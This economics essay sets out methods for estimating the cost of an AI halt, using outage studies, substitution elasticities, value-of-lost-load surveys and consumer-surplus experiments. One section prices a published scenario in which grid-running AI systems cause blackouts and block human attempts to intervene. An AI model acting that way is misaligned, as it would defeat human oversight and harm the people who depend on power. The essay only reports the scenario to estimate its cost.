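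Finally, the formula measures losses against an ordinary day, so it can include losses the shutdown didn't cause. India cut mobile internet in Rohtak in February 2016 in response to street demonstrations, and West put the cost at $190 million. Any shop that had already closed because of the demonstrations would have lost its sales anyway. The GDP figure used for an AI halt should likewise be what the economy was producing when the halt was ordered.

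### Going sector by sector

Estimates for satellite navigation avoid some of these problems because they are based on what each industry would do without the service. RTI International, an American research institute, studied ten industries in 2019 and estimated that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. This approach can also include seasonal differences that a single national share would leave out. The loss could be about 50 percent higher if the outage happened in the planting season, because many farmers steer their tractors by GPS.

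The consultancy London Economics estimated in 2023 that losing satellite navigation would cost the United Kingdom £1.4 billion over 24 hours and £7.6 billion over seven days. The seven-day figure averages about £1.1 billion a day, so multiplying the first day's cost by seven would overstate the weekly cost by almost 30%.

The American loss is less than 2 percent of a day's GDP, while the British loss on the first day is close to a fifth. Britain is unlikely to depend on satellites ten times as much, so much of the difference probably arises because London Economics counted things GDP mostly leaves out, such as drivers' lost time and slower emergency services. An estimator who borrows a share from either study has to check whether it measures output or welfare.

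### The formula for an AI halt

An AI version of the formula can combine the sector-by-sector approach with fallback and recapture. For each sector:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{value added per day} \times s \times (1 - f) \times (1 - r) \times \text{days}$$

Here *s* is the share of work that AI does, *f* is the part of that work the fallback can do, and *r* is the part of the remaining loss that people make up afterwards. Suppose a country's software companies add $2 billion of value a day and AI writes half the code. If developers can write two-thirds of the AI's share by hand, the daily loss is $333 million. If they make up 40 percent of that with overtime after the halt, it falls to $200 million. Repeating this for every sector and adding up the results gives the total. For a long halt, *f* and *r* need new values every week or so, because firms hire and retrain while customers give up waiting.

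This estimate should not include West's multiplier. If the estimator has already counted the output of firms that use AI, applying the multiplier would count much of that output again.

The dependent share is by far the weakest input. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day, which official statistics measure to within a few percent, and the length of a halt is a choice. Several published figures on AI could serve as the share, and they give very different losses. If the share is the 2.2 percent of work hours that workers say AI saves them, the loss is $1.8 billion a day. If it is the 6.3 percent of hours in which they use AI, the loss is $5.2 billion. If it is the 39.2 percent of workers who use AI in a given week, the loss is $32 billion, which would require two in five workers to stop work entirely.

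In the formula, time saved stands for *s* and *f* together, because it already accounts for people doing the work themselves more slowly. Using it for *s* and then subtracting a fallback would subtract the fallback twice. Weekly use is much broader, because it includes everything those workers do, even work done without AI. Both measures miss most embedded AI.

Internet researchers had a figure for the size of the digital economy, although it was a poor guide to dependence. Statistical offices have no comparable category for output that relies on AI, and a figure that was right last year may already be too low. COST handles outdated figures by assuming growth of 10 percent a year, but the share of hours in which Americans use AI grew by about half in under two years. It would be better to measure AI reliance directly in a few sectors and publish the total as a range, showing how much of the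 range comes from uncertainty about the share of output that relies on AI.

Even a well-measured share leaves out links between sectors. If card payments failed, the formula would count the payment companies' lost value added, which is small, but not the losses of shops that could no longer sell, unless somebody had included those separately.

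## How substitutes and bottlenecks change the loss

A country can spend very little on an input, such as card payments, and still lose a great deal when that input disappears. An input's share of spending gives a good estimate of the loss from a small cut, but the loss from a large cut depends mostly on how well and how quickly people can replace the input.

### Hulten's theorem and where it fails

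The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an economy with competitive markets, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales:

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \lambda_i \, \Delta \ln A_i$$

Here *Y* is the economy's output, *A* is the productivity of producer *i*, and λ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. For small changes, Δ ln is roughly the percentage change. If productivity falls by 1 percent at a company whose sales equal 4 percent of GDP, output falls by about 0.04 percent.

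The theorem works because a competitive price measures what the last unit is worth to buyers, so losing a few units costs about what they sold for. The price is a much poorer measure of the value of the units that buyers would give up last. A household that loses a tenth of its electricity can turn off some lamps, but if it loses all its electricity, the food in the fridge spoils.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrate the problem with Walmart and American electricity production, which each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP. Hulten's theorem gives the same loss for both if each suffers the same shock, though a large failure of the electricity supply would plainly do more damage. They show that the theorem is only a first approximation, because the sales share itself changes during a large shock. When buyers have no good replacement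 for a scarce input, they bid up its price so far that they spend more on it in total while getting less of it. A better approximation uses the average of the shares before and after the shock:

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_{\text{before}} + \lambda_{\text{after}}\right) \Delta \ln A_i$$

Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks cut world output by 0.61 percent, accounting for the rise in oil's share of spending during the 1970s. With the original share alone, the estimate would have been 0.23 percent.

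### Halving an input that costs 2 percent

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with others. If it is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in an input's relative price leads producers to use about 0.5 percent less of it relative to other inputs. If it is zero, they need the input in a fixed proportion and can't replace any of it.

A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, turns this number into a loss. If everything else stays fixed, output as a fraction of its normal level is

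$$Y = \left[\alpha\, g^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where α is the input's share of costs, *g* is the fraction of the input that remains, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the share is 2 percent, half the input disappears, and the elasticity is 0.5. Both exponents are then −1. Half to the power −1 is 2, so the bracket is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 = 1.02. Output is 1/1.02, or about 0.98, a loss of 2 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and for a milder cut. The loss at an elasticity of 1 comes from the limit of the formula, which is *g* to the power α.

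| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost when a fifth of the input disappears | Output lost when half disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 39% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |

Multiplying the 2 percent cost share by cuts of 20 and 50 percent would give losses of 0.4 and 1 percent. These estimates are close when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or more, but far too low when it is near zero. At exactly zero, the cost share doesn't affect the loss, so the same cut to an input that makes up 0.01 percent of costs would reduce output just as much.

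The size of the cut also matters far more when the elasticity is low. At an elasticity of 0.1, increasing the cut from a fifth to a half raises the loss from 1.3 to 24 percent. The retailer from the earlier example would face the larger cut first and then the smaller one. Its staff can answer half of the usual questions on the first day and, with temporary workers, four-fifths after ten days.

For a complete halt, the input should be the work that needs doing, such as answering questions, and *g* should be the fraction of it that people and the remaining software can still do. Setting *g* to zero would be wrong. With an elasticity of 1 or less, the formula would then give an output of zero, but the economy managed without generative AI in 2021.

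### The forecast for German gas

The best-documented use of this method followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when Germany was getting about 55 percent of its gas from Russia. In March, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that stopping Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run.

They used Baqaee and Farhi's model of the world economy, which covers 40 countries and 30 industries and uses real trade data to track what each industry buys from the others. This let them test the fear that a gas shortage would spread through supply chains, with less gas leading to less glass, fewer bottles, less medicine and worse hospital care. In the model, buyers at each link could partly switch to something else or import the product. The team also made simpler estimates, including some with the single formula above, and the largest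 loss in any of its calculations was 2.3 percent. The team rounded this up to 3 percent because it had left out the effect of consumers cutting back as they grew poorer.

Critics expected far worse. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups put the loss at 6 to 12 percent of output, and the head of an industry-funded institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

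Russia reduced gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that German GDP still grew by almost 2 percent that year. GDP fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, industry used 26 percent less gas than usual and households used 17 percent less. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, but the rest of industry declined only slightly, so the feared chain reaction did not happen. BASF cut ammonia production in Germany and imported ammonia instead, some of it from its own plants abroad.

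Moll and Schularick belonged to the original team, so they were judging their own forecast. Growth of 2 percent also doesn't show that the cutoff cost nothing, because the forecast estimated the loss relative to a Germany that still had Russian gas. Their case against the worst predictions is still strong, because a 12 percent loss would mean the economy had been on course to grow by about 12 percent without the cutoff.

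The outcome is weaker evidence of how Germany would have coped with a shortage it could not fill. The lost Russian gas equalled 41 percent of earlier consumption, but extra gas from other countries equalled 33 percent, and Germany also put gas into storage. Consumption fell by about 20 percent. In the table, a cut of that size is survivable even at very low elasticities, but a 50 percent cut at those elasticities is not.

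### What carries over to an AI halt

Germany's first advantage was trade. A country that halted AI alone could likewise buy translations, software or scan readings from foreign firms that still had AI, unless its halt order banned such purchases, but no country could do this in a worldwide halt.

Baqaee and Farhi point out that different industries' products tend to be poor substitutes for each other, while firms within an industry can usually replace one another. The elasticity of substitution used in an estimate should therefore depend on how many AI companies shut down. It could be well above 1 if only one does and close to zero if all of them do.

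Germany also had time to adapt. Moll and colleagues note that a glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but that some did switch when they had enough time. They argue that Germany could have coped with a cutoff in April as well, because households use little gas in summer and industry would have had until winter to adapt. AI use has no comparable summer lull. In a week-long halt ordered without warning, most firms would have only the substitutes they had already prepared. Karen Pittel, one of the German forecasters, argued in EconPol Europe's *Stopping Russian Energy Imports Could Cost Germany 3 Percent* (2022) that incentives to save and replace fuel should start even when no embargo is imminent.

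The third advantage was the price of gas. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, praised the forecast but stressed that such models assume governments leave price signals and incentives intact. Germany largely did. It paid households a fixed sum based on their past use but still charged the full market price for each extra unit, so everyone had a reason to save. The high price led the users who needed gas least to stop buying it.

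An AI halt would also shut down the market for AI. If officials allowed some systems to keep running, they would have to choose who could use them, and they would probably know less about each user's needs than they could learn from market prices. Prices could still determine who gets substitutes for AI. Temporary workers, for example, would go to the firms that offered the highest pay, although these might not be the firms whose failure would do the most harm.

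The German debate also shows why firms' estimates of their own losses can mislead. Managers may be right that their plant can't run without an input but overestimate the harm to the economy, because their customers can buy elsewhere. A survey of firms after a proposed halt would therefore probably overstate the national loss, though it could understate it if many firms were counting on the same spare workers.

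### Coding with and without AI

Software gives the best evidence so far of how AI's work combines with people's. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Among developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes to the code) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50 percent, and released versions rose by only 30 percent.

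The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This estimate is only suggestive, because they fitted their model to autocomplete alone and call it highly stylised.

Reversing these gains gives a rough idea of the loss from a halt. A developer who went from 2.8 times the old number of commits back to the old number would lose 64 percent of commits but only 23 percent of releases. The 23 percent figure is not far from the loss of about a sixth implied by the time savings that coders reported in the European Central Bank's survey.

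The loss to users could be smaller still. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. But Demirer and colleagues could not measure software quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. A count of releases also gives a missing security repair the same weight as a missing game.

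Suppose AI doubles the amount of code a company writes while its reviewing capacity stays the same. With the estimated elasticity, and the weight of 0.75 that Demirer and colleagues put on the earlier stage, reviewed code rises by 43 percent. If the AI stops and the company writes half as much code, reviewed code falls by 30 percent, back to its original level. This assumes that developers return to their old way of working without having lost any skill, and that their employers have not reorganised in the meantime.

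Suppose the company had also doubled its reviewing capacity. Reviewed code would have doubled, and the same halt would cut it by 46 percent, because the extra reviewers would have too little to review. The company could move some of them back to writing code, provided they still knew how. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and put more resources into the late stages. This is sensible advice for getting more out of AI, but following it would increase the loss from a halt. The modest loss suggested by today's figures should therefore not be projected far into the future.

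### When AI becomes a required step

The coding figures are reassuring partly because developers can still write code by hand. But if an AI system approves every transaction or routes every delivery and nothing else can do its job, halting it stops that work, however little the system costs.

Even then, the loss depends on whether workers can change jobs. Suppose 2 percent of a country's workers check payments, AI makes them twice as fast, and no sale can go through without a check. When the AI stops, the same workers can check only half as many payments. If nobody can join them, half of all sales stop. If workers could move instantly from other jobs, the number of checkers would nearly double, and Baqaee and Farhi's formula gives a loss of only about 2 percent. The real loss would start near 50 percent and fall towards 2 percent as the country found and trained more checkers.

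For a required step, *s* in the daily-output formula should be the share of output that has to pass through that step, not the share of work that AI does. For example, if a retail sector adds $1 billion of value a day, AI might do 1 percent of the work but approve the card payments behind 60 percent of sales. With no fallback, using AI's share of the work gives a loss of $10 million a day, while using the share of output that depends on AI gives $600 million.

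If banks keep fixed rules ready that can handle 95 percent of those payments, the loss falls from $600 million to $30 million a day. If they have to rebuild the rules first, the loss stays close to $600 million a day until they finish, apart from the customers who pay cash or come back later. For required steps, finding out whether the fallback works, and how soon, is therefore worth more effort than measuring how much AI the sector uses.

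## Costs by customer and duration: the method used for power cuts

Electricity planners usually estimate the cost of a power cut by asking customers what it would cost them. The answers depend heavily on who the customer is and how long the cut lasts, and a single figure for the daily share of GDP lost doesn't show those differences.

### Three ways to value a lost megawatt-hour

Planners express the result as the value of lost load, usually per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is roughly the electricity 900 American homes use in an hour. A new power line that costs $20 million and will prevent 1,000 MWh of shortages over its life is worth building if the value of lost load is above $20,000 per MWh.

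The cheapest way to find the value is a production function, which relates a country's output to the electricity it uses. The simplest version divides output by electricity use. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year and buys about 3.9 billion MWh, which works out to about $7,700 of output per MWh. *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), which the consultancy Brattle wrote for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, warns that this method might understate the value for businesses in the short run and overstate it in the long run, as they learn to use less power.

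Another way to estimate the cost of power cuts is to look at what people spend on backup. Suppose a dairy pays $6,000 a year for a generator that supplies 1 MWh during 20 hours of power cuts. The dairy must value that electricity at $6,000 or more. This evidence comes from real decisions, but there is little of it where power rarely fails, because even a firm that would suffer badly in a cut may not buy a generator it expects to use once in ten years.

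The third way is a survey. Brattle reviewed 11 earlier studies and judged surveys the most comprehensive method. However, people may not do what they say they would, and they may not know what a cut would cost them.

### Why official values differ so much

Brattle surveyed Texans in spring 2024 and got complete answers from 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses. The values are for an unannounced power cut on a weekday afternoon.

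| Value per MWh, by customer | 1-hour cut | 4-hour cut | 8-hour cut | 16-hour cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $3,964 | $2,039 | $1,407 | $1,091 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $253,454 | $195,591 | $239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $8,064 | $6,507 | $9,463 |
| All ERCOT customers | $35,685 | $13,340 | $10,435 | $13,581 |

The Texas utility commission adopted the analysis in August 2024, according to Utility Dive. The one-hour value is close to the $32,503 that the Southwest Power Pool, a neighbouring grid operator, had calculated for its own region.

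For a one-hour cut, the small-business value is about 170 times the household value, mainly because small businesses use so little electricity. A shop that draws 2 kilowatts and loses $1,330 in an hour loses $665 per kilowatt-hour, or $665,000 per MWh. A factory could lose far more money in that hour and still have a much lower value, because it would have used thousands of times as much electricity.

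Brattle also asked businesses to estimate their costs but asked households what they would pay to avoid the cut, and a poor household can't offer much however badly it needs the power. Small businesses are less likely than large ones to own a generator.

The published values imply that small businesses account for more than half of the $35,685 average for all customers, though they use only about 3 percent of the electricity. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about $25,000 to $53,000. In a shortage, operators rarely cut off the large industrial sites that connect directly to high-voltage lines. Brattle calculated that leaving these sites out would raise the average to $61,394.

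Australia's energy regulator (AER) publishes similar figures for cuts of up to 12 hours. In its 2024 review, values rose for all but one group of households and fell sharply for businesses, most of all in industry. Household values rose partly because homes lost fewer kilowatt-hours in a cut, which raises the value of each one even if the inconvenience is the same. Business values fell mainly because businesses were willing to pay a smaller share of their electricity bills for reliability. CaPPRe and Synergies Economic Consulting (2024), who designed the Australian survey, estimated what businesses would pay to avoid a cut, whereas Brattle estimated what a cut would cost them, so the Australian and Texan industrial values measure different things.

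### Customer damage functions and the ICE Calculator

A customer damage function is a formula for estimating a customer's loss from a power outage, based on the outage's duration and timing and the customer's sector and size. The best-known set is in the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, a free online tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The original version used surveys from 1989 to 2012, mostly from the US West Coast and Southeast. Version 2.0 replaced it in April 2025, using surveys from 2022 to 2024. Version 2.2, released in February 2026, added more responses and seven explanatory factors, according to Berkeley Lab's *ICE Calculator Version 2.0 and 2.2 Comparison*.

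Larsen, Carney and Eto (2026), in *ICE Calculator 2*, describe how the laboratory and its partners built the new version from 4,156 household responses and 5,287 from businesses and other organisations. They offered each household a hypothetical backup service. A household that agreed to pay $5 to avoid a two-hour cut, for example, then had to say whether it would pay $10. If it said yes to the first price and no to the second, the service was worth between $5 and $10 to it. They asked organisations for itemised costs and added them up:

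$$\text{Direct cost} = \text{lost production} + \text{outage-related costs} - \text{outage-related savings}$$

Lost production excludes whatever the organisation makes up later, so the formula already allows for recapture. The related costs include overtime, restarting machines and spoiled materials, and the savings include wages not paid and fuel not used.

The team then fitted curves to the answers. For households, the expected cost is

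$$E(\text{cost}) = e^{\,a + b_1 \ln D + b_2 (\ln D)^2 + \dots}$$

where *D* is the length of the cut in minutes, *a* and the *b*s are numbers estimated from the survey, and the dots stand for other variables, such as annual electricity use, income, a backup generator, working from home and serious health conditions. The exponential keeps the cost above zero. Organisations needed a different approach because many of them reported no loss at all. The team estimated the probability that a cut costs an organisation anything, then multiplied it by the expected cost for those that do lose something. If the probability is 80 percent and the expected cost is $4,500, the estimate is $3,600. The variables here include the industry, annual electricity use, the day of the week and whether the customer had warning.

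For households, duration was by far the best predictor of cost. Adding it to the model reduced prediction error by 29 percent on the measure the team used, while all the other variables together reduced it only slightly. The table shows the average costs in 2025 dollars.

| Length of cut | Average cost to a household | Average cost to an organisation | Organisations reporting no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
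| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $548 | 48% |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $3,571 | 21% |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $7,708 | 14% |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $13,878 | 8% |

The cost of a power cut rises steeply at first and then more slowly. A cut of a few minutes costs an average organisation $548, because machines stop and someone has to restart them. Each extra hour costs about $690 between the second hour and the eighth, and about $390 between the eighth and the twenty-fourth. The slowdown is probably partly due to opening hours, since a shop that closes at six loses little more overnight.

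Suppose a town has 10,000 homes and 500 organisations, all with average characteristics, and the power fails for eight hours. The homes lose about $266,000 and the organisations $3.85 million, for a total of $4.1 million. Multiplying the two-hour costs by four would give $7.6 million, which is 84 percent too high. For a real town, the estimator would also enter the mix of industries, because a town built around a hospital and one built around a factory could have very different losses.

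The fitted curve is less reliable for short cuts. In the survey answers, a momentary cut cost an organisation about $1,000, nearly twice the curve's figure, and a two-hour cut cost a household $7.66, about 30 percent below the curve's figure. The curve matches the answers much better at 8 and 24 hours.

### Outages of days or weeks

The ICE Calculator stops at 24 hours, and the survey doesn't support extending its estimates to a week. Continuing the curve at $390 an hour would put an organisation's loss at about $70,000, while multiplying the one-day cost by seven would give $97,000. Brattle estimated values for cuts of one and three days but advised against using them directly to plan for long emergencies, because few customers have lived through one and the nature of the costs changes.

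Larsen and colleagues found that most households would temporarily move elsewhere if a cut lasted more than 24 hours, and that most organisations would shut down until the power returned. Households can move in with a relative across town who still has electricity, but not if the whole region has lost power. A closed factory also affects suppliers and buyers who still have power, and a survey that covers only each electricity customer's own losses misses those effects.

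For a three-day cut, the ICE team therefore asked customers what they would do and did not ask about cost. Analysts can feed answers like these into a model of the regional economy, similar to the trade model that Bachmann and colleagues used for German gas, to estimate how closures in one industry affect the others. As part of its work on short and long outages, Berkeley Lab has built a separate Power Outage Economics Tool, which featured in a study in *Nature Communications*, according to T&D World's *Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory Help Utilities Understand Power Outage Costs* (2025).

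Estimating deaths requires separate evidence, however long the power cut lasts. Some households in Brattle's survey said that losing power would endanger someone's life, but the amount a family would pay to avoid a cut is a poor measure of that danger.

### A three-month shortage priced in *The Loss of Control Playbook*

The Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies the value of lost load to a much longer emergency. It estimates that a three-month shortage of 5 to 15 percent of European and American electricity would cost $2.26 trillion. The estimate is based on a scenario in which AI systems that run the power grid cause blackouts and block human attempts to intervene.

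The two economies buy about 6.6 billion MWh a year, or about 1.64 billion in three months. Five percent of that is 82 million MWh, which at $10,000 per MWh is a loss of $0.82 trillion. Fifteen percent is 246 million MWh, which at $15,000 per MWh is a loss of $3.69 trillion. The average of the two losses is $2.26 trillion.

The arithmetic is correct, except that the appendix gives the lower figure as $0.82 billion instead of $0.82 trillion. Averaging the two extremes raises the result somewhat. The shortage and the price are both low in one case and both high in the other, so the high case dominates the average. Using the middle shortage of 10 percent and the middle price of $12,500 gives about $2.05 trillion.

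The price is harder to defend. Stix and colleagues took it from Brattle's values for cuts of 8 to 16 hours in Texas, as an approximation for long or rolling blackouts. Whether that is reasonable depends on how operators share out the shortage. If they rotate the cuts so that everyone loses the same amount, a 5 percent shortage means about 70 minutes a day without power, and a 15 percent shortage about three and a half hours. Brattle's one-hour value would then give a loss of $2.9 trillion for the small shortage, and its four-hour value would give $3.3 trillion for the large one, so the loss would be nearly the same for a shortage three times as large.

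If operators could instead cut off only households, Brattle's 16-hour value of $1,091 would put the cost at $90 billion for the small shortage and $270 billion for the large one. No government would cut off homes to keep every office supplied, and grids aren't built to cut off only homes. Still, the tenfold difference shows that the estimate depends at least as much on who loses power as on how much is missing.

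The cost of each lost unit of electricity should also fall over time. Nearly all of Brattle's values are for a surprise cut, and Brattle found that warning reduced the cost for every class of customer. After a month of scheduled blackouts, a bakery would bake at different hours. The European Union and the United States together produce roughly $12.5 trillion in three months, so the high case implies that losing 15 percent of the electricity would cut output by almost 30 percent, which is plausible for the first afternoon but much less so for the tenth week.

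Stix and colleagues call their scenario conservative, and in some respects it is. The estimate leaves out deaths, unrest and damage to equipment, and Brattle's main average is lower because it includes large industrial sites, which operators rarely cut off. The estimate is best read as a sign that the loss would be in the trillions if people adapted very little.

### The unit of service for AI

Estimating a value of lost load for AI requires a unit to replace the megawatt-hour. The obvious candidate is the token, a chunk of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies already count tokens for billing.

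An average loss per token would understate the losses of small users, as an average loss per unit of electricity does for small businesses, and probably by more. Suppose a bookkeeper uses 200,000 tokens a day and would lose $200 a day without them, while a software company uses 500 million and would lose $20,000. The bookkeeper's loss is $1,000 per million tokens and the company's is $40. The average across both is also about $40, which would put the bookkeeper's loss at $8 a day instead of $200.

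The number of tokens also changes for reasons unrelated to dependence on AI. If a new model uses five times as many tokens to do the same job, the loss per token falls by four-fifths, though the total loss from a halt is the same. And a fraud filter or a scan-sorting system may not use tokens.

The user-hour fits existing surveys, which already measure the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, but it leaves out agents that work unattended and AI built into other products. The completed task, such as a claim processed or a payment checked, is closest to what customers lose. It is a good unit for comparisons within one line of business but a poor one across several, because a task can take a second or a week.

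It seems best not to choose a single unit at the start. The ICE team first estimated what an event cost each type of customer, then worked out the cost per kilowatt-hour. An AI survey could likewise estimate what a one-day halt would cost a dental practice with ten staff, then multiply by the number of such practices. For payment systems and similar services, where the operator has a count of tasks, the unit could be the task.

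### Whom to survey and what to ask

Customer classes should be based on how customers use AI and what they could still do without it. Reasonable classes would be households, small firms, large firms, companies whose agents work unattended, public services, and operators of required steps such as payment approval. The last group may be tiny, but its answers could outweigh those of all the other groups.

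The heaviest users will be the hardest to survey. The ICE team wanted 483 responses from the very largest electricity customers and got 35, even with help from the utilities' account managers. Brattle got only 36 from large customers and had to borrow data from another survey. AI use seems similarly concentrated, since Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of workers account for more than half of the hours saved. A simple random sample could therefore miss most of the loss.

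For organisations, the survey could start from a base case in which all AI from every supplier stops without warning at 9 a.m. on a weekday. Each respondent would answer for some of these four durations: an hour, a day, a week and a month.

1. Which work would stop, and how much of it could staff or other software do at first and by the end of the halt?

2. How much revenue would you lose for good, after catching up?

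3. What would you spend on overtime, temporary staff, checking and restarting?

4. What would you save, for example on AI fees?

5. How would the total change with a week's notice, if only your main supplier stopped, or if you could use an earlier version of the same model?

6. Which outside firms or workers would you turn to for help?

The fifth question copies the ICE surveys, in which respondents itemised their costs once and then said how the total would change if one circumstance changed. The last question, which has no equivalent in those surveys, would show whether many firms plan to hire the same people.

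Suppose a claims-handling company normally earns $100,000 a day. During a one-day halt its staff do $60,000 of the work by hand, and over the next week they catch up on another $30,000. The overtime costs $8,000, checking the handwritten records costs $1,000, and the company saves $2,000 in AI fees. The ICE formula gives a direct cost of $10,000 + $8,000 + $1,000 − $2,000 = $17,000, less than half of the $40,000 the company failed to earn on the day. For society as a whole, most of the saved fees are a transfer from the AI supplier, so the estimator should subtract only the computing cost that the supplier avoids.

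For a halt of a week or a month, the first and last questions should carry more weight than the costs that respondents report, because almost no manager has run a modern firm through a month without AI. For the same reason, the ICE team did not ask for the cost of a three-day power cut.

### Where the comparison with electricity fails

Most machines do nothing without electricity, but AI has partial substitutes nearly everywhere, such as search engines and the clerks who used to do the work, so its loss curve probably has a different shape. A power cut does much of its damage in the first minutes, while many AI tasks, such as drafting a report, can wait a few hours with almost no loss. The loss from an AI halt may therefore start close to zero, rise more than in proportion to the halt's length for several days as deadlines pass and backlogs grow, and then level off as firms find replacements.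 But losses start immediately where AI performs a required step. A payment system that needs AI to approve transactions, for example, would fail as abruptly as a lift in a power cut.

Unlike megawatt-hours, AI services also vary in quality. Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to draft 10,000 letters to patients a day, and an order forces the hospitals to switch to an earlier model. Each letter now takes a doctor four minutes to correct instead of one. The hospitals lose 500 hours of doctors' time a day, although they still get every letter they ask for. A method that counts only unserved demand would put this loss at zero. For a partial halt, the estimator has to price the drop in quality, using the extra time people spend and the extra mistakes they miss.

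Many people don't know which of their tools contain AI, so they can't estimate what losing it would cost them, as they can for a power cut. Suppliers would have to answer the survey questions about embedded AI instead.

Adding up the losses that firms report can also overstate the loss to the economy. The ICE Calculator is for local power cuts, in which a restaurant without power loses customers to one in the next town. The restaurant rightly reports the loss, but much of it is a transfer to its competitor. In a society-wide AI halt, competitors would be disrupted too, so more of each firm's reported loss would be a real loss to the economy, unless customers turned to firms that never used AI. The survey would have to tell respondents that everyone else's AI was off as well, or they would answer as if they could switch supplier.

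People who have recently been through a power cut also tend to give higher estimates. In the ICE results, a household that had a power cut in the past year put the cost of a 24-hour cut at $56.85, compared with $46.08 for one that had not. Real software failures can provide a cost per affected user to check survey answers against, but they may also raise those answers. An AI survey taken just after a large outage could give noticeably higher values than one taken the month before, even if nobody's dependence on AI had changed.

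## What consumers lose: surveys of willingness to give up a service

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them, so economists can't use what people pay to work out what the service is worth, and losing it would hardly change GDP. GDP could even rise. If a student who loses a free chatbot pays a tutor $40 for an hour's help, the $40 counts as output, even though she was better off with the chatbot.

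Economists measure the loss directly by asking people for their willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up a service for a stated time. Someone who gives up a paid service also stops paying for it, so the answer is already net of the price and equals consumer surplus, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains. The subscriber in the earlier example, who pays $20 a month for an assistant worth $50 to her, should accept $30 to give it up for a month.

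### Paying people to leave Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, gave a representative sample of American Facebook users a choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for money. Each person saw one sum between $1 and $1,000. The researchers said they would carry out the choices of one respondent in 200, picked at random, and would pay those who gave up Facebook only after checking that they had stayed off it for the month.

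Respondents do best to answer truthfully, because each sees only one offer and can't raise it by exaggerating. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $50 to a user. She may miss a $10 gain if she turns down $60, and she may lose $10 in value if she accepts $40. But with a 1-in-200 chance of payment, a $10 mistake costs her only 5 cents on average, so she has little reason to think hard about her answer.

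Varying the payment offered for giving up Facebook shows what share of people would keep it at each price. The median, at which half would give it up, was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error were too wide to tell whether the value had fallen. In a laboratory version with European students, the median for giving up a service for a month was €536 for WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and zero for Twitter.

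The team then used Google Surveys to ask Americans about giving up a whole category of service, such as all search engines, for a year in return for a hypothetical payment. The team collected 64,940 answers over the two years, about 500 for each sum offered in each category.

| Category | Median value of a year's access, 2017 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $13,947 to $22,080 |
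| Email | $8,414 | $6,886 to $10,218 |
| Maps | $3,648 | $2,687 to $5,051 |
| Video | $1,173 | $940 to $1,490 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $700 to $1,020 |
| Social media | $322 | $240 to $432 |
| Music | $168 | $129 to $217 |
| Messaging | $155 | $114 to $210 |

*The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the search figure hard to believe. The eight medians add up to about $32,000, close to the median American's income that year. Such a total is possible, since nothing limits what a person can ask for and many people need search and email for their jobs, but it means the figures can't be read as amounts people would or could spend.

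The ranking of the categories seems more reliable than the amounts. The team separately asked people to repeatedly pick the best and worst items from lists of losses, including pay cuts, and the results correlated strongly with the values above. But the European students wanted more money to give up WhatsApp for one month than Americans wanted to give up all messaging services for three years. Americans had other ways to send a text, while the students had arranged much of their lives through one app, so neither value would apply to the other group.

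### The estimate for generative AI

In August 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published the first national estimate of AI's value to consumers, in the *Wall Street Journal*. The average user wanted $98 to go without generative AI for a month, and 82 million Americans used it, which comes to about $97 billion a year (quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics, *Accounting for free goods in GDP*, 2025). That was about a third of 1 percent of American GDP. The companies' US revenue from these tools was much smaller, at roughly $7 billion in 2024 (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

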